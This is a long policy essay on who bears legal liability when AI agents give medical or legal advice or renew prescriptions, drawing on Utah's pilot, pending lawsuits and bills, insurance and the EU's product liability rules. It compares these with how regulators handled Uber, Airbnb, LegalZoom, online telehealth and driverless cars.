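Suppose instead that the patient had asked a general chatbot whether she could keep taking her remaining tablets, and it had said yes. No doctor, company clinic or pharmacist would have been involved. She could sue the developer for negligence or a defective product, as the Florida pastor with the embolism has sued OpenAI, but the developer would argue that she made the decision herself.

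Someone suing over a chatbot's medical advice might not gain much by proving that it practiced medicine without a license. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court held that a chiropractor's lack of a medical license was not in itself evidence that he had treated a patient carelessly. The state legislature later changed this rule for medicine. The court did accept that someone who treats patients as a doctor would must meet a doctor's standard of care. A chatbot that claims to be a psychiatrist might therefore be held to that standard, while one that keeps telling users to see a doctor has a better defense.

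### When the state has waived its rules

Utah's waiver does not remove patients' right to sue. The agreement makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating its system and requires it to cover the state's costs if someone brings a claim against the state over the pilot.

The waiver could still affect the trial. A company that followed a state-approved protocol can present this as evidence of care, although following the rules is rarely a complete defense. If it departed from the protocol, the patient can use the protocol as evidence against it. Telehealth providers in Utah normally have to give patients access to their medical records, but the agreement exempts the AI from this duty. This may make her case harder to prepare, since she might have to sue before she can see the agent's logs.

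### When the patient signed a release

Companies can also try to escape liability through their terms of service. Mello (2026) raised this concern about Doctronic in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, and Utah now forbids broad disclaimers in its pilots.

Courts might refuse to enforce these liability waivers anyway. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), a hospital required a patient to sign away his right to sue before admitting him. California's supreme court threw out the release because medical care is essential and a sick patient is in no position to bargain. Utah's supreme court considered the same factors in 2007, when it upheld a waiver signed by a competitor in a ski race. Prescribing a blood thinner is much closer to the hospital care in *Tunkl* than to a ski race. Similarly, the American Bar Association's model rules bar lawyers from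 limiting malpractice liability in advance unless the client has a separate lawyer for that agreement.

Courts are more likely to enforce a clause that sends disputes to private arbitration, because federal law favors such clauses. The patient would keep her claim but lose the right to have a jury decide it.

### Is *Nippon Life* really a product case?

An insurer is suing OpenAI over a former claimant's court filings, accusing it of practicing law without a license. A commentary on the Stanford Law School blog argues that product liability would suit the facts better and would let the court avoid deciding whether software can practice law. The court would instead ask whether OpenAI could foresee that people would use ChatGPT in legal disputes, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. The commentary suggests that such a design would include fixed refusals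 to draw legal conclusions about a user's own case, warnings about information the system lacks (such as a court's local rules), and independent vetting before release.

The commentary also distinguishes liability for what a chatbot tells a particular user from liability for how the company designed it. Liability for individual answers could make every conversation a potential lawsuit. A ruling on design would give the whole industry a standard to follow. It would also make OpenAI's October 2024 ban on relying on ChatGPT for legal advice less useful as a defense, because a company generally can't cure a dangerous design by telling people not to use the product in a foreseeable way.

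Product liability is a useful way to think about future cases, but it has a serious problem in Nippon Life's. It mainly compensates people for injuries, such as a patient's bleeding ulcer, and for damage to property, whereas the insurer's loss was the money it spent on lawyers. In *Moorman v. National Tank* (1982), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a plaintiff generally can't use product liability to recover purely financial losses.

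The proposed design, a chatbot that refuses every question about a user's own case, would have stopped Dela Torre's motions, but it would also refuse to help a tenant with a good defense and no lawyer. A jury judging the design would have to consider that harm.

The insurer's claim for abuse of process doesn't depend on whether a chatbot can practice law, as the National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) points out. But the claim normally requires an improper purpose, which raises the question of what software can intend.

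### Can software intend harm?

Lawyers have proposed three answers. One is to look for intent in the agent's behavior, as Nippon Life does when it cites persistence and adaptation. Another is to look for intent in the people behind the agent. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court examined a programmer's state of mind to decide what his trading program "knew" when it sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. That worked because the program followed fixed rules that one person had written. Nobody at OpenAI decided what ChatGPT would tell Dela Torre, so the same test would usually find no intent in such cases.

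*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes judging the companies that deploy AI by objective standards, such as whether they took reasonable care to reduce the risk, instead of trying to determine the AI's intent. This seems the most practical approach for professional work, because malpractice and product claims don't require proof of intent.

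A plaintiff might regret trying to prove that an AI agent intended harm. Proof of intent could bring punitive damages, but liability insurance usually excludes harm that the policyholder intended. If a court treated the agent's intent as the company's, the insurer might refuse to pay.

### Whom people blame

Jurors will decide many of these cases, and experiments suggest that AI affects how they judge doctors. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) asked US adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Without AI, 56.3% sided with the patient. This rose to 72.9% if an AI had spotted the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. If the AI had missed it too, 50.0% sided with the patient, which was not significantly different from the result without AI.

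Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave about 2,000 US adults stories in which a doctor's treatment had harmed a patient. To the participants, doctors who accepted an AI's advice to give standard care seemed less liable than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected its advice got no similar protection.

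Overruling an agent therefore looks riskier for a supervising doctor than following it, at least when its advice is conventional. This gives her another reason to approve renewals without much thought. However, real jurors hear experts and argue with each other. Both studies also involved a doctor who made the final decision, so they don't show how jurors would treat an agent that acted alone.

In a survey, LaRocco and colleagues asked prescribers about a case in which an AI agent issued a new prescription and the patient had a serious reaction. Respondents rated the responsibility of five parties from 0 to 5. On average, they assigned more to organizations (the developer, the regulator and the health system) than to the clinician and the patient, whether or not the agent had asked for a review.

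The agent's confidence also affected blame. When the agent had acted alone, respondents blamed the organizations 0.29 points more if it had been highly confident than if it had been unsure. When a clinician had reviewed the case and agreed with the agent, respondents blamed her 0.16 points less if the agent had been confident. They blamed patients least in every version, although the patients had consented to the use of AI.

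Most of these respondents came from a single university hospital system, and clinicians have an interest in blaming someone else. One respondent wrote that if clinicians were responsible at all, they would never want to use AI. In a survey by Khullar and colleagues (2021), 66% of the public thought doctors should be responsible for errors in care that uses AI, compared with 57% of doctors.

### Insurance

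A plaintiff who wins a judgment collects little if the defendant can't pay. Doctronic has a malpractice policy that covers its AI, according to Fortune (2026), and Marketplace reported that the company calls it the first of its kind. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now requires every company in its pilots to either hold malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI or insure itself before enrolling any patients.

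The requirement is useful because ordinary policies may not cover an AI agent's errors. Malpractice policies typically cover professional services by the people they insure, so an insurer could dispute a claim over a decision no professional made. Policies for software companies cover errors in software but often exclude bodily injury. General business policies often exclude professional services. Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to exclude generative AI from these policies, using standard clauses from Verisk, which writes forms for the industry. The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" AI exclusion for some types of professional and management liability.

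Insurers worry most about many claims arriving at once. Doctors make mistakes independently, so an insurer can predict roughly how many there will be. But one faulty update could make an agent repeat the same mistake with every similar patient. The Cicero Institute's model bill gives $1 million per claim and $3 million in total as an example of suitable coverage. If an update injured 50 patients with claims of $400,000 each, the total would be $20 million. The bill directs regulators to consider the number of patients, and they should probably give that instruction more weight than the example.

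Some insurers sell coverage for AI, but they want evidence first. Armilla, which offers policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, tests a model before covering it and can pay out if its performance later falls well below the original level. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company ties its coverage for AI agents to an audit against a published standard. These checks could make insurers an effective second regulator, since they lose money when an agent fails. But insurers will care most about mistakes that lead to successful lawsuits, and patients won't sue if they don't realize that an agent harmed them.

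### Proposed changes in the United States

The Cicero Institute's model bill would close several gaps in the patient's case. A licensed company would have a provider–patient relationship with anyone who reasonably relied on its AI for a health care decision. A court would judge the agent by the bill's careful-human standard, so the patient could sue the company without finding a careless employee. The company would have to keep insurance for claims made after it shuts down. Its medical director would not be automatically liable for what the agent did.

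In return, the bill would cap damages for pain and other non-economic losses while a company is in the regulatory sandbox. Each state would set the cap. It would apply only if the company had substantially complied with the act and obtained informed consent, and would not apply to gross negligence, recklessness or willful misconduct. The patient could still recover full medical bills and lost income.

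Such caps are common in malpractice law, and Utah already limits these damages to $450,000. But they are hardest on people who don't earn much. Suppose a jury awarded the woman with the ulcer $60,000 for medical bills and $340,000 for pain, and her state had chosen a cap of $250,000. She would get $310,000 instead of $400,000. A surgeon with the same injury could add a year's lost salary, which the bill doesn't cap. Retired people take many of the drugs these agents renew, so the patients most exposed to the agents' errors would often lose the most from the cap.

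Members of Congress disagree about whether developers or professionals should be liable for AI errors. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from many lawsuits when professionals use their AI to serve clients, as long as the developers publish certain information about the AI. A doctor, for example, would then bear more of the risk, on the theory that she can judge the tool. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would instead treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers under federal law. Both bills were introduced in 2025 and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them.

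A newer discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). This would clearly help the victim of an agent that broke into a hospital's computers, but it may not help the patient, who chose to use the service and got the renewal she asked for.

### The European Union's new rules

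EU countries must put a revised Product Liability Directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. The directive defines software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. American courts are still debating whether software is a product. Under the directive, developers of components, such as a language model inside a medical agent, can be liable too. Free open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

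The directive also makes cases easier to prove. If a patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. A court can also presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Companies can't use contract terms to escape liability, and they remain responsible for defects caused by their own updates.

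However, the directive doesn't treat information as a product. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the old rules, the EU's top court held that wrong advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. A chatbot company might try the same defense for bad medical advice, though it sells software rather than a newspaper. The defense would be weak if an AI agent sent the prescription itself.

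## How did regulators respond to Uber, Airbnb and earlier software that did licensed work?

Before AI companies, Uber sold a licensed service without a license in many cities, and most American lawmakers responded by giving it lighter rules than taxis had. Some cities eventually imposed strict rules on Airbnb, but only after years of weak enforcement. Companies that sold legal documents, eye tests, dental aligners and prescriptions online had more mixed results. They are closer precedents for AI agents because they had to deal with professional boards and health regulators.

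### Uber

Uber launched in San Francisco in June 2010. It usually entered a market with a high-end car service and then added a cheap one, UberX, in which people without a commercial license drive passengers in their own cars. Most big American cities limited the number of taxis. In New York, the right to run one taxi cost about $1.3 million in 2014 and about $250,000 two years later, according to Thelen's *Regulating Uber* (2018).

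California's transport regulator sent cease-and-desist letters to Uber, Lyft and SideCar, and issued $20,000 citations for operating without authority. Uber replied that it was not a passenger carrier, and that federal and state policy shielded internet services from this kind of regulation. SideCar called itself a technology platform. OpenAI now makes a similar argument about ChatGPT in the Nippon Life case.

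The regulator rejected the argument but settled with the companies in 2013 and let them operate while it wrote new rules. That September, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013) created a new category, the transportation network company. The company needs a state permit, but its drivers don't. It must train drivers, check their criminal records and have their cars inspected. It must also carry at least $1 million of insurance per incident, which is stricter than the requirement for limousines, according to the commission's *CPUC Establishes Rules for Transportation Network Companies* (2013).

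By May 2017, 45 state legislatures had passed laws on ride-hailing, and 37 states had taken away some or all of their cities' power to regulate it, according to the Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *State vs. Local Control at the Center of Legislative Debates* (2017). Taxis mostly stayed under the old city rules. In *How Uber and Lyft Prevent Cities From Protecting Drivers and Communities*, the National Employment Law Project, a labor advocacy group, traces this use of state law to override city rules to the tobacco and gun industries.

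#### Austin

Uber and Lyft could lose in a city and still prevail at the state level. In December 2015, Austin's council required ride-hailing drivers to give fingerprints, as the city's taxi drivers already did. The companies' supporters forced a referendum with a petition. On May 7, 2016, about 56% of voters sided with the council, The Texas Tribune (2016) reported. The companies spent more than $8 million on the campaign, or over $200 for each of the 38,539 votes they won.

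Uber and Lyft left Austin two days later. About 10,000 drivers lost that work, according to *Over 10,000 Uber and Lyft Drivers Not Working* (2016) by the Institute for Justice, which campaigns against licensing rules. Smaller services that accepted fingerprinting moved in, including the nonprofit RideAustin.

A year later, Texas passed HB 100. It replaced the cities' rules with a state permit, a $5,000 annual fee and background checks without fingerprints. Uber and Lyft returned on May 29, 2017, and Austin lost its power to issue permits to ride-hailing companies and drivers, Community Impact (2017) reported. RideAustin and another competitor had followed the rules that Austin's voters chose. RideAustin's rides fell from 59,000 in the week before Uber and Lyft came back to 22,000 in the week beginning June 4, and the other competitor left the city, according to The Texas Tribune.

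#### London

London's regulator, Transport for London (TfL), had more leverage because Uber held a license there and could lose it. TfL granted Uber a five-year license in 2012 and refused to renew it in September 2017. On appeal, a magistrate granted Uber a 15-month license. TfL refused again in November 2019 after finding "a pattern of failures" (TfL, *Uber London Limited found to be not fit and proper*, 2019).

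The most serious failure was in Uber's app, which let 24 people put their own photos on other drivers' accounts. Passengers took 14,788 trips with these impostors or on their accounts. TfL also had consultants examine how Uber tested and released software changes, and they rated the process below the standard they expected of such a company.

Uber kept operating during its appeal and used the time to fix these problems. By the hearing at Westminster Magistrates' Court (2020), a second firm hired by TfL had found the software process fit for purpose. Regulatory breaches had fallen from 55 in the third quarter of 2018 to four in the second quarter of 2020. Uber won an 18-month license, according to CiTTi Magazine.

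The London case is the most useful Uber example for designing AI agent licenses. Transport for London (TfL) never stopped Uber from operating, but short licenses gave the company a strong reason to improve. TfL also treated careless software updates as a safety problem, which is a bigger concern for an AI agent that writes prescriptions than for a ride-hailing app.

#### The European ruling

In 2014, a taxi drivers' association in Barcelona sued Uber for unfair competition because neither the company nor its drivers had taxi licenses. Uber wanted to be classed as an "information society service," which EU law protects from many national rules. In December 2017, the EU's top court ruled that Uber was a transport service, so each country could decide what license Uber needed. The court reasoned that the app was indispensable to both drivers and passengers, and that Uber had "decisive influence"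 over how the drivers worked (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The service provided by Uber connecting individuals with non-professional drivers*, 2017).

By then the ruling had little practical effect. Uber said that it already operated under transport law in most EU countries, Agence Europe reported.

### Why Uber usually won in the United States

In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, Barry and Pollman (2016) use the term "regulatory entrepreneurship" for going into a business with a plan that relies heavily on getting the law changed. This goes further than regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging a business so that it falls outside a rule that binds its competitors. Arbitrage works under existing law as long as the gap stays open, whereas Uber needed the law to change, or at least regulators to stop enforcing it.

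A company like Uber typically starts where the law is unclear, grows until it is "too big to ban," and then asks its users for political help. In 2015, New York Mayor Bill de Blasio wanted to limit Uber's growth in the city. Uber added a "de Blasio" feature to its app that showed 25-minute waits and led users to a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor dropped the plan.

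Barry and Pollman argue that this strategy works best for a business that can add users quickly, contact them easily and appeal to affluent people as well as those with a sympathetic story. A company can treat small fines as a cost of doing business, but the threat of prison deters its executives. Mobile payment companies, for example, have been more cautious than Uber because some states make it a felony to transfer money without a license. State and local rules are also easier to challenge than national ones, because a company can choose where to fight first and doesn't have to win everywhere.

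*Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (Collier, Dubal and Carter, 2018) argues that Uber got away with ignoring the old taxi rules more than it got them repealed, and then largely got its way in the new ones, a pattern the paper calls "challenger capture." Passengers and drivers had little independent power, and Uber spoke for them when their interests matched its own. This served passengers better than drivers, whose complaints about pay and employment status went to court, mostly without success.

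Organized taxi companies didn't stop Uber in most American cities. *Uber Über Regulation* found that regulators had approved ride-hailing in 31 of the 40 largest. Organized opposition reduced acceptance only somewhat.

Thelen compared the United States with two countries where Uber got less of what it wanted:

| | United States | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the dispute took place | Mostly city councils and state legislatures | Courts, soon after launch | National politics |
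| Who opposed Uber | Local taxi companies, with unions in some cities | National taxi associations and transport authorities | Taxi companies, unions and tax authorities |
| Main argument against it | Unfair competition, safety and drivers' employment | Unfair competition and disregard for the law | Drivers' untaxed income |
| Result | Ordinary drivers may carry passengers | Ordinary drivers may not, and Uber nearly left | Ordinary drivers may not, but the state adapted its taxi rules |

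German taxi companies won a nationwide injunction against Uber's cheap service in September 2014, within months of its launch. Uber had few drivers and long waits then, so hardly anyone would miss the service. In a 2019 lecture reported by STIAS, a South African research institute, Thelen concluded that governments have to act before Uber builds a large, loyal customer base.

That is good advice, but three countries are too few to prove a general rule. New York is also a partial exception. Its city council capped the number of ride-hailing cars in August 2018, after several drivers in financial trouble killed themselves. By then Uber was far bigger than when it beat de Blasio.

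#### Was the outcome good?

*Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) defends this kind of lawbreaking as an overlooked source of democratic feedback. If many people use an illegal service, legislators learn that the old law may be blocking something people want. Barry and Pollman are cautiously optimistic too, but they think popularity is a poor guide when the harm falls on other people or when users can't tell what they are giving up. Both exceptions apply to much professional work. For example, a patient may like getting a prescription quickly because she doesn't know what the agent failed to ask.

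*Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus* (Cohen, Hahn and colleagues, 2016) estimated that passengers got about $1.60 of benefit beyond the fare for every dollar they spent on UberX, or $6.8 billion across the United States in 2015. When demand was high, Uber calculated an exact price multiplier and then rounded it, so two people could see noticeably different prices under almost identical conditions. The researchers compared how many people booked at those prices to estimate how much passengers would have been willing to pay. One of the researchers worked for Uber, and the figure leaves out losses to taxi owners and the effects on traffic.

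Estimates of the harm are less certain. Barrios, Hochberg and Yi (2020), in *The Cost of Convenience*, compared American cities before and after ride-hailing arrived and found that traffic deaths rose by about 3%. They suggest the services put more cars on the road. But Anderson and Davis (2021), using Uber's data on where people took rides, found that Uber reduced traffic deaths by about 4%, probably because fewer people drove drunk.

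American police record every fatal crash, which gave these researchers unusually good data, but they still disagree about whether Uber increased or reduced traffic deaths. Nobody keeps a similar record of people who lost a valid legal claim or stayed on the wrong drug, so the net effect of AI agents will be even harder to measure.

### Airbnb

Airbnb ran into laws in many cities that reserved short stays for hotels or restricted them in apartments. For years, cities mostly tolerated its hosts. To catch a host, an inspector had to work out which apartment a listing referred to, because Airbnb did not show the exact address until someone booked.

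San Francisco legalized short rentals in 2014 on condition that hosts registered with the city, but most didn't. In November 2015, voters rejected Proposition F, which would have tightened the rules, by ten percentage points. By one count that Barry and Pollman cite, television advertising against the measure exceeded advertising for it by more than 120 to 1. The city then made the platforms responsible for taking bookings only for registered hosts. Airbnb sued, but settled in 2017. By early 2018, its San Francisco listings had fallen by about half.

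Internet companies often argue that federal law protects them from liability for what their users post. In *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019), a federal appeals court held that this protection didn't block the city's ban on processing bookings for unregistered homes, because the ban regulated transactions the companies took part in and didn't require them to police what hosts wrote. A state could use the same distinction for AI agents by regulating the prescription or the court filing without regulating the conversation that led to it.

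#### New York's Local Law 18

New York City's response was the strictest. Under Local Law 18, which the city began to enforce in September 2023, anyone renting out a home for less than 30 days must register, live there, be present during the stay and take no more than two guests. Platforms may not process payments for unregistered hosts. Short-stay listings fell from about 22,000 in August to about 3,000 in October, according to the monitoring project Inside Airbnb. Many hosts switched to stays of 30 days or more, which the law doesn't cover.

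Rents kept rising afterward, but they might have risen more without the law, so the increase does not support Airbnb's claim that the law failed. There was also little reason to expect a large difference. *The Distributional Impact of the Sharing Economy on the Housing Market* (Calder-Wang, 2021) estimated that Airbnb cost New York's renters $178 million a year, after subtracting what some of them earned as hosts. That is about $7 a month for each of the city's roughly 2.1 million renting households. Even if the law removed the whole effect, the change would be hard to see in a city where rents often rise by more than that in a month.

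The law was therefore very effective at removing listings but probably did little for the average tenant. A licensing board could make the same mistake with AI by counting the chatbots it has stopped without checking whether clients are better off.

#### The opposite European ruling

A French hotel industry association complained that Airbnb was acting as an estate agent without the license required by France's Hoguet Law. But in December 2019, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Airbnb, unlike Uber, was an information society service. France couldn't enforce the license requirement against Airbnb because France had never notified the European Commission of it, according to the court's *France cannot require Airbnb to hold an estate agent's professional licence* (2019).

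The court saw Airbnb's service as separate from the lodging, EUbusiness reported. Hosts and guests had other ways to find each other, and hosts set their own prices. Uber, by contrast, had created a transport service that wouldn't have existed without its app.

By this reasoning, a website that connects patients with independent doctors resembles Airbnb. A company whose AI agent examines the patient and picks the drug is harder to present as an intermediary, because no independent professional provides the service. The company controls that service even more completely than Uber controls its drivers.

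Since May 20, 2026, an EU regulation has applied to short-rental platforms wherever a country or city requires hosts to register. Platforms must display the registration numbers, check some of them at random and send the authorities regular data on bookings. This gives cities the information they lacked when Airbnb's early hosts were so hard to catch, though the regulation doesn't limit rentals.

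### Boards run by competitors

Taxi commissions and city councils usually don't consist of taxi drivers, but dentists generally run dental boards. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that boards controlled by members of the profession they regulate can be liable under antitrust law.

Six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental board were practicing dentists elected by other dentists. When beauty salons and mall kiosks began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged, the board sent at least 47 letters telling them and their suppliers to stop and warning that unlicensed dentistry was a crime. Most stopped, although no court had ruled that whitening was dentistry and the state's dental law didn't mention it directly.

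The FTC, which enforces antitrust law as well as consumer protection law, treated this as a group of competitors shutting out rivals. The board claimed the immunity from antitrust law that states normally have, but the Supreme Court rejected the claim 6–3. It held that a board controlled by active members of the profession it regulates has immunity only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must not be a competitor, must have the power to veto or change the board's decisions, and must actually review the substance of those decisions rather than merely be able to.

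This puts many boards at risk. Law professor Rebecca Allensworth found that state law required about 85% of licensing boards to have a majority of active license holders. The ruling does not protect companies from legislatures, though, and antitrust law won't stop a state from passing a law against AI therapy. State supreme courts also keep their antitrust immunity when they themselves make rules for lawyers, so the ruling helps less against them than against a medical or dental board.

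#### LegalZoom

LegalZoom sells wills, company papers and other documents that its software fills in from online questionnaires. In 2008, the North Carolina State Bar told it to stop practicing law without a license. LegalZoom kept operating and sued the bar in 2011. By then it was too popular for regulators to shut down quietly. The company reported that its customers had set up more than 20% of California's new limited liability companies that year.

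LegalZoom's position improved after the dental ruling. In June 2015, it filed a $10.5 million antitrust suit against the bar. Under a settlement that October, LegalZoom could keep operating if a local lawyer reviewed its templates and it told customers that the forms were no substitute for a lawyer's advice. The next year, the state legislature put similar conditions into law. Texas had already excluded legal software from the practice of law in 1999. In 2021, LegalZoom got a license in Arizona to own a law firm.

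In *In re Reynoso* (2007), a federal appeals court held that the company behind a bankruptcy website, which was less popular than LegalZoom, had practiced law. The website's software chose which property the customer could protect from creditors, and the company had advertised it as an expert system that knew the law. A court-appointed trustee discovered the website when he found errors in one customer's papers and asked who had prepared them. LegalZoom's customers rarely had to answer such questions about their wills.

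#### Teladoc and SmileDirectClub

Two months after the dental ruling, Teladoc, which offers doctor's visits by phone and video, sued the Texas Medical Board over a rule that effectively required doctors to see new patients in person before prescribing. A federal judge blocked the rule, and in 2017 the legislature allowed remote prescribing.

SmileDirectClub sold clear plastic aligners to straighten teeth. Customers took a mold at home or had their teeth scanned in a shop, and a dentist licensed in their state reviewed the case remotely. In 2018, Georgia's dental board required a licensed dentist to be in the building during these scans, even though a scan is only a series of photographs. The requirement would have removed most of the savings from remote review.

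The company sued the board's members, who argued that the state had supervised them because the governor had approved the rule. A federal judge let the antitrust claim proceed because the company alleged that the governor had approved the rule without a real review. In 2021, an appeals court dismissed the members' attempt to have the case thrown out early. That year, Alabama's dental board also agreed to drop a similar requirement after the FTC brought a case against it.

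SmileDirectClub was right about the scans, but some customers said its aligners had damaged their bite. In 2023, the company agreed with the attorney general of the District of Columbia to release more than 17,000 refund recipients from nondisclosure agreements. It went bankrupt that September and shut down in December, leaving customers in the middle of treatment with no one to finish it. The dentists' self-interest was a good reason to doubt their rule, but regulators couldn't judge the company's safety from it.

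### Online eye exams

Opternative, later called Visibly, started selling online eye tests in 2015. Customers looked at a computer screen and answered questions on a phone. An eye doctor then reviewed the results and wrote a prescription for glasses. Doctronic's Utah pilot has so far worked in much the same way.

Optometrists objected that people who skipped a full exam might not learn that they had glaucoma, which often has no early symptoms. South Carolina's legislature agreed, and in 2016 it barred doctors from prescribing glasses on the basis of an automated test alone. Governor Nikki Haley had vetoed the bill because she saw it as protection for one industry, but the legislature overrode her. The dental ruling did not help Opternative because the legislature itself had made the rule, so the company sued under the state constitution. The case was still unresolved five years later.

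After the American Optometric Association complained, the FDA also warned Opternative in 2017 that it was selling a medical device without permission. The company withdrew the test in 2019. In 2022, the FDA cleared a narrower product that measures how clearly people see but doesn't work out a new prescription.

A human doctor signed every Opternative prescription, but the FDA still objected to the product after leaving it alone for two years. The product eventually reached the market legally, in a version that did less. Companies that offer AI prescribing under a state waiver could also face an FDA objection years after launch.

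### Tax software

Tax software does professional work for tens of millions of Americans, and no board has seriously tried to stop it, mainly because few licensing rules applied to tax preparation. Anyone may prepare a federal tax return for pay, although a few states have their own rules. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) tried to require exams and continuing education for paid preparers, but in *Loving v. IRS* (2014) a federal appeals court held that Congress had never given it that power.

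Taxes are also an easy field for software. Most of the rules lead to a number that the IRS can check against reports from employers and banks, so it catches many mistakes. The customer usually pays for them, though some companies promise to cover penalties caused by their own calculation errors. The Tax Court has rejected software error as an excuse, observing in *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000) that tax software is only as good as the information people enter.

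Once tax software companies were established, they too defended their market. In 2002, they agreed to offer free filing to many taxpayers, and the IRS promised not to build a competing service, a promise that lasted until 2019. The IRS launched its own free program in 2024, but the industry lobbied against it, and the government dropped it after two tax seasons. If AI agents take over a profession's routine work, the companies selling them may defend the resulting rules as hard as the profession defended its own.

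### Telehealth prosecutions

Online prescribing of stimulants is the clearest case in which fast growth did not make companies too big to ban. In 2020, the federal government suspended its rule that doctors must usually see patients in person before prescribing controlled substances. Companies such as Cerebral and Done then offered quick online appointments for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), for which doctors often prescribe the stimulant Adderall.

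In June 2024, federal agents arrested Done's founder, Ruthia He, and its clinical president, David Brody. Prosecutors accused them of a scheme that provided more than 40 million stimulant pills and brought in over $100 million. They alleged that Done limited the information its prescribers saw, kept first visits short, and refused to pay for follow-up care. Patients could get refills through an automatic monthly request. A jury convicted both executives in November 2025. Cerebral avoided prosecution in 2024 by agreeing to pay more than $3.6 million.

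Done's prescribers were licensed, but prosecutors argued that the company had designed a system in which a license no longer meant that anyone was exercising judgment. The same danger arises when a doctor approves an AI agent's prescription renewals in seconds.

The arrests also interrupted patients' care. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention warned that 30,000 to 50,000 people might lose access to their medication. The risk to so many patients didn't protect Done, perhaps because few politicians want to defend a company accused of selling Adderall to people who don't need it. An AI agent that renews blood pressure tablets faces much less risk of a similar prosecution. Utah's pilots exclude controlled substances, and federal drug-trafficking law, which carries sentences of up to 20 years, doesn't apply to ordinary medicines.

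### Does the comparison with Uber hold for AI agents?

General chatbots already have far more users than Uber had when it beat de Blasio. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. A chatbot company can reach all its users through its app, as Uber did. But people use chatbots for many things, and they could still use them for everything else if a rule only barred legal advice. Some users would be annoyed, but probably less than riders who lose a way to get home.

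Specialized agents are in a much weaker position. Utah's prescription pilots started small, and a state could end a program of that size without much protest. But such an agent could grow faster than Uber once a state allowed it to. Uber struggled in Munich because it couldn't recruit enough drivers. An agent needs only more computing power to expand, at least when no doctor has to approve each case, so regulators who want to follow Thelen's advice and act early would have less time.

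Harm from professional advice is also harder to see than harm from a bad driver. A passenger can tell that the driver doesn't match the photo, and London's regulator could count the trips where this happened, but a client whose will is invalid may never find out. This helps companies whose harm goes unnoticed, but it can also hurt careful companies, which can't easily show that they are safe. Legislators may then react to a few terrible cases, such as a chatbot encouraging someone's suicide.

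Doctors and lawyers are stronger opponents of AI agents than taxi companies were of Uber. They have national associations, as the German taxi industry does, and the public trusts them more. Doctors can also make a credible argument about patients' safety, whereas taxi owners mostly asked politicians to protect the value of their permits. But a profession isn't always united. Stockholm's oldest taxi company welcomed Uber because Uber would push the industry to modernize. A doctor who can treat twice as many patients with an agent's help may not want it banned, even if her colleagues do.

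Regulators can find and fine the company behind a commercial AI agent more easily than thousands of drivers or hosts. When the police in Paris fined drivers, Uber paid the fines. An agent that prescribes must also send its orders to pharmacies, which have their own licenses to protect. A chatbot that only gives advice doesn't have to go through a licensed business in this way, and anyone can run an openly downloadable model without going through a company. Many states treat practicing medicine without a license as a felony, which Barry and Pollman would expect to deter executives more than California's $20,000 citations did.

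The biggest difference between Uber and AI agents may be the workforce. Uber's drivers signed petitions and appeared in its advertisements, where one called the job "a blessing." Politicians who voted against Uber were threatening their constituents' income. An AI agent has no drivers to campaign for it, and the workers with the most at stake are often the ones it could replace. Its best advocates would probably be patients in places with too few doctors, or tenants who can't afford a lawyer. LegalZoom had no such workforce either and still won in North Carolina, but it needed seven years, an antitrust suit and a lawyer to review its templates.

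## What do driverless car permits show about speed?

Several American states let driverless taxis carry paying passengers, even though these taxis too have no drivers to campaign for them. They are the longest-running case of a machine doing work for which a person needs a license. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, began testing in California in 2014 with a human ready to take over, and started charging for rides with nobody at the wheel in 2023. Waiting for approvals took up a fairly small part of those nine years.

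### Who is the driver?

Traffic law was traditionally written as if every car had a driver, who held a license and got the ticket if the car ran a red light. In 2017, Texas adapted its law by naming the owner of the automated driving system as the operator, whether or not the owner was in the car. The system itself was "considered to be licensed," in wording preserved in FindLaw's *Operator of Automated Motor Vehicle* (2024).

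The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* (2025) now makes the automated driving system the operator whenever it is switched on, and nobody needs a driver's license. Any ticket goes to the company the state has authorized to run the car, or to the car's owner if there is no such company.

Arizona reached much the same result. The Arizona Legislature's *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles* counts the system as the driver and exempts it from the chapter on driver's licenses. The police may ticket whoever filed the paperwork for the car.

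Neither state makes the software pass a driving test. The legislatures removed the license requirement and let the police ticket a company. Lawmakers could settle the argument over the word "person" in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI* the same way, by making the company behind an agent responsible for any licensing violation. But a ticket deals only with the traffic offense, so someone injured by a driverless car still has to sue under the ordinary rules on negligence and defective products.

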